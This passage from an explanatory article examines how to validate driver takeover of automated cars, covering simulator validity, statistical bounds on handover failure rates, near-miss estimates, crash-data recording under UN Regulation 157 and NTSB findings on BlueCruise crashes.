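The researchers concluded that the simulator had relative validity but not absolute validity. They based the claim of relative validity on correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 between simulator and road times, but they had sorted each set from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Two sorted lists can correlate strongly even if the original times were unrelated, so the result shows only that the times had similar distributions. Taking control was the slower of the two tasks in the simulator but very slightly the faster on the road, which is weak support for relative validity.

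The groups also differed in other ways. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could use a pedal, the wheel or a stalk. The Tesla drivers had extra training and more experience with driver assistance. Designers therefore cannot use the 1.5-second difference to convert simulator times into road times.

Studies disagree about how a simulator's realism affects takeover performance. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments with basic simulators, whereas a model in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) associated the most realistic simulators with shorter times. In the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, times averaged 2.67 seconds in basic simulators, 2.84 in intermediate ones, and 2.57 in moving simulators and real cars. The disagreement may arise because these studies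 used different tasks and levels of urgency.

Simulators are best for comparing designs and for staging failures that could kill someone on a real road. On a test track, engineers can check real braking and whether drivers notice a seat vibration while the car is moving, though drivers may feel safer there than on a public road. Only road use shows how often handover requests occur and how owners behave after several months. Repeating a few conditions in all three settings would show whether the simulator's ranking of designs holds on the track and the road.

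### How many clean handovers are enough

If each handover has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, this bound is about 3/*n*.

| Handovers without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 14 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
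| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An experiment in which all 40 drivers succeed is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of 7%. To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 handovers fail, a designer needs about 30,000 handovers without a failure, which is 1,000 cars making one handover a day for a month. If one handover fails, the designer needs about 47,000. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too many, since a fleet of 100,000 cars, each making one request a day, would have about ten failures a day.

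The calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, but handovers by the same person are not. If 1% of drivers sleep through every request, a test with 100 drivers has a 37% chance of including none of them, even if each driver makes 300 handovers, for a total of 30,000. First failures are even harder to test, because each person can supply only one, so testing 30,000 of them would require 30,000 people.

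Designers can run fewer tests by testing the driver and the car separately. If 300 drivers all respond, and the car stops safely in all of 300 tests without a driver, each failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. Multiplying these bounds puts the chance of both failing below 1 in 10,000 after 600 tests, although the confidence that both bounds hold is nearer 90% than 95%.

Multiplying the rate at which drivers fail to respond by the rate at which the car fails to stop safely gives the combined failure rate only if the two failures are unrelated. Heavy fog, for example, might delay the driver and also blind the car's sensors. If drivers fail to respond to 1 in 100 handover requests, and the car fails to stop safely in one in ten of those cases, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000. Engineers should therefore test automatic stops in the conditions where drivers are likely to fail. The calculation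 also leaves out drivers who respond and then crash, so those cases need a separate test.

### Simulation and near misses

A computer can simulate 30,000 handovers overnight using a model of the driver. Those runs can reveal errors in the car's software, but they do not count as 30,000 observations of people. If the model doesn't include drivers falling asleep, running more simulations won't show what happens when a driver does.

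Simulation is more useful when designers concentrate on dangerous situations and then weight each result by how often the situation occurs.

| Situation | Share of handovers | Failure rate in tests | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned motorway exit | 99% | 0.001% | 0.00099% |
| Road works | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0009% |
| Stopped vehicle beyond a bend | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |

The total is about 0.0039%, or 1 in 26,000, which is well within the limit. But if stopped vehicles account for 0.5% of handovers instead of 0.1%, the total rises to about 1 in 8,400 and the design fails. The result depends as much on knowing how often rare situations occur as on simulating them well.

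Near misses provide evidence sooner than crashes because they are more common. Suppose 30,000 handovers with a new design produce 60 near misses, and earlier data show one crash for every 200 near misses. The expected number of crashes is 0.3, or one per 100,000 handovers. This estimate assumes the ratio stays the same in the new design. A louder alarm might make drivers brake late and hard, producing more near misses but fewer crashes. A driver who never looks up may crash without having had a near miss.

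### What to record

To judge a handover afterwards, investigators need to know:

- which mode the system was in and what it displayed;
- when it gave each alert or request, and why;
- where the driver was looking and whether they were holding the wheel;
- what the driver did with the steering and pedals;
- what the car detected and did.

United Nations Regulation 157, which sets rules for Level 3 cars, covers much of this list. Besides takeover requests and deactivations, the car must record when it starts an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, when it weakens or blocks the driver's input, and when it detects a collision or severe failure. Each entry must identify the software version. Investigators must be able to read the data after a crash as severe as those in standard tests, even if the car has lost main power.

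The regulation does not require a record of where the driver was looking. An entry can show that the car requested a takeover because the driver was unavailable, but not what the driver was doing. Each recorded time can be off by a second, so a recorded interval of 3 seconds between request and deactivation could be anywhere from 1 to 5 seconds, which is too imprecise to compare takeover times. Designers who want to learn from handovers in use should record more than the regulation requires.

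Whoever tests a handover should decide in advance what result would make them act. If the promised failure rate is 1 in 10,000, they should expect two failures in 20,000 handovers. If that rate is correct, six or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time, so seeing that many is a good reason to investigate or restrict the system. If a software update changes the alerts or their timing, they need new evidence, because the earlier results came from a different design.

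### Crashes missing from the records

US federal rules do not require Level 2 cars to record how their automation was operating. Ford did so voluntarily, but the NTSB found serious gaps in the data from the two BlueCruise crashes. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer did not record the crash, and one stream of data sent to Ford lacked the last five and a half minutes. In Philadelphia, the computer saved only the last 2 seconds before impact. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on.

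Carmakers must report certain Level 2 crashes to the regulator, NHTSA, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other carmakers reported fewer than 10 each.

Those numbers cannot show which system is safest. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars sent automatically, while at most two of Ford's 35 reports began with data from a car. Ford's data also did not include whether an airbag had inflated. The carmakers have different numbers of cars on the road, and drivers use some systems more than others. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of these crashes.

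The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record whether the automation was available and engaged, any rejected attempts to activate it, alerts to the driver, and faults. NHTSA had planned to consider similar recording rules but dropped the plan in 2025. A separate US rule extends ordinary crash recordings from 5 to 20 seconds but doesn't add data about automation. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

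### Signs of a weak safety argument

A reviewer should be suspicious of:

- a claim with no failure rate, or a limit that the company set after seeing the results;
- average response times with no count of people who never responded;
- tests on employees or professional drivers, presented as evidence about ordinary users;
- results that combine first failures with later ones, or come from people who knew a failure was coming;
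- a set of failures that are all obvious and all come with a request;
- no comparison with the person alone or the machine alone;
- thousands of handovers by a few people, counted as if they were independent;
- two small probabilities multiplied together without a search for a common cause;
- simulated drivers whose slowest responses nobody has checked against real ones;
- "no reported crashes" from a company that has no reliable way of learning about crashes;
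- operator errors excluded as "misuse", when the design depends on the operator not making them.
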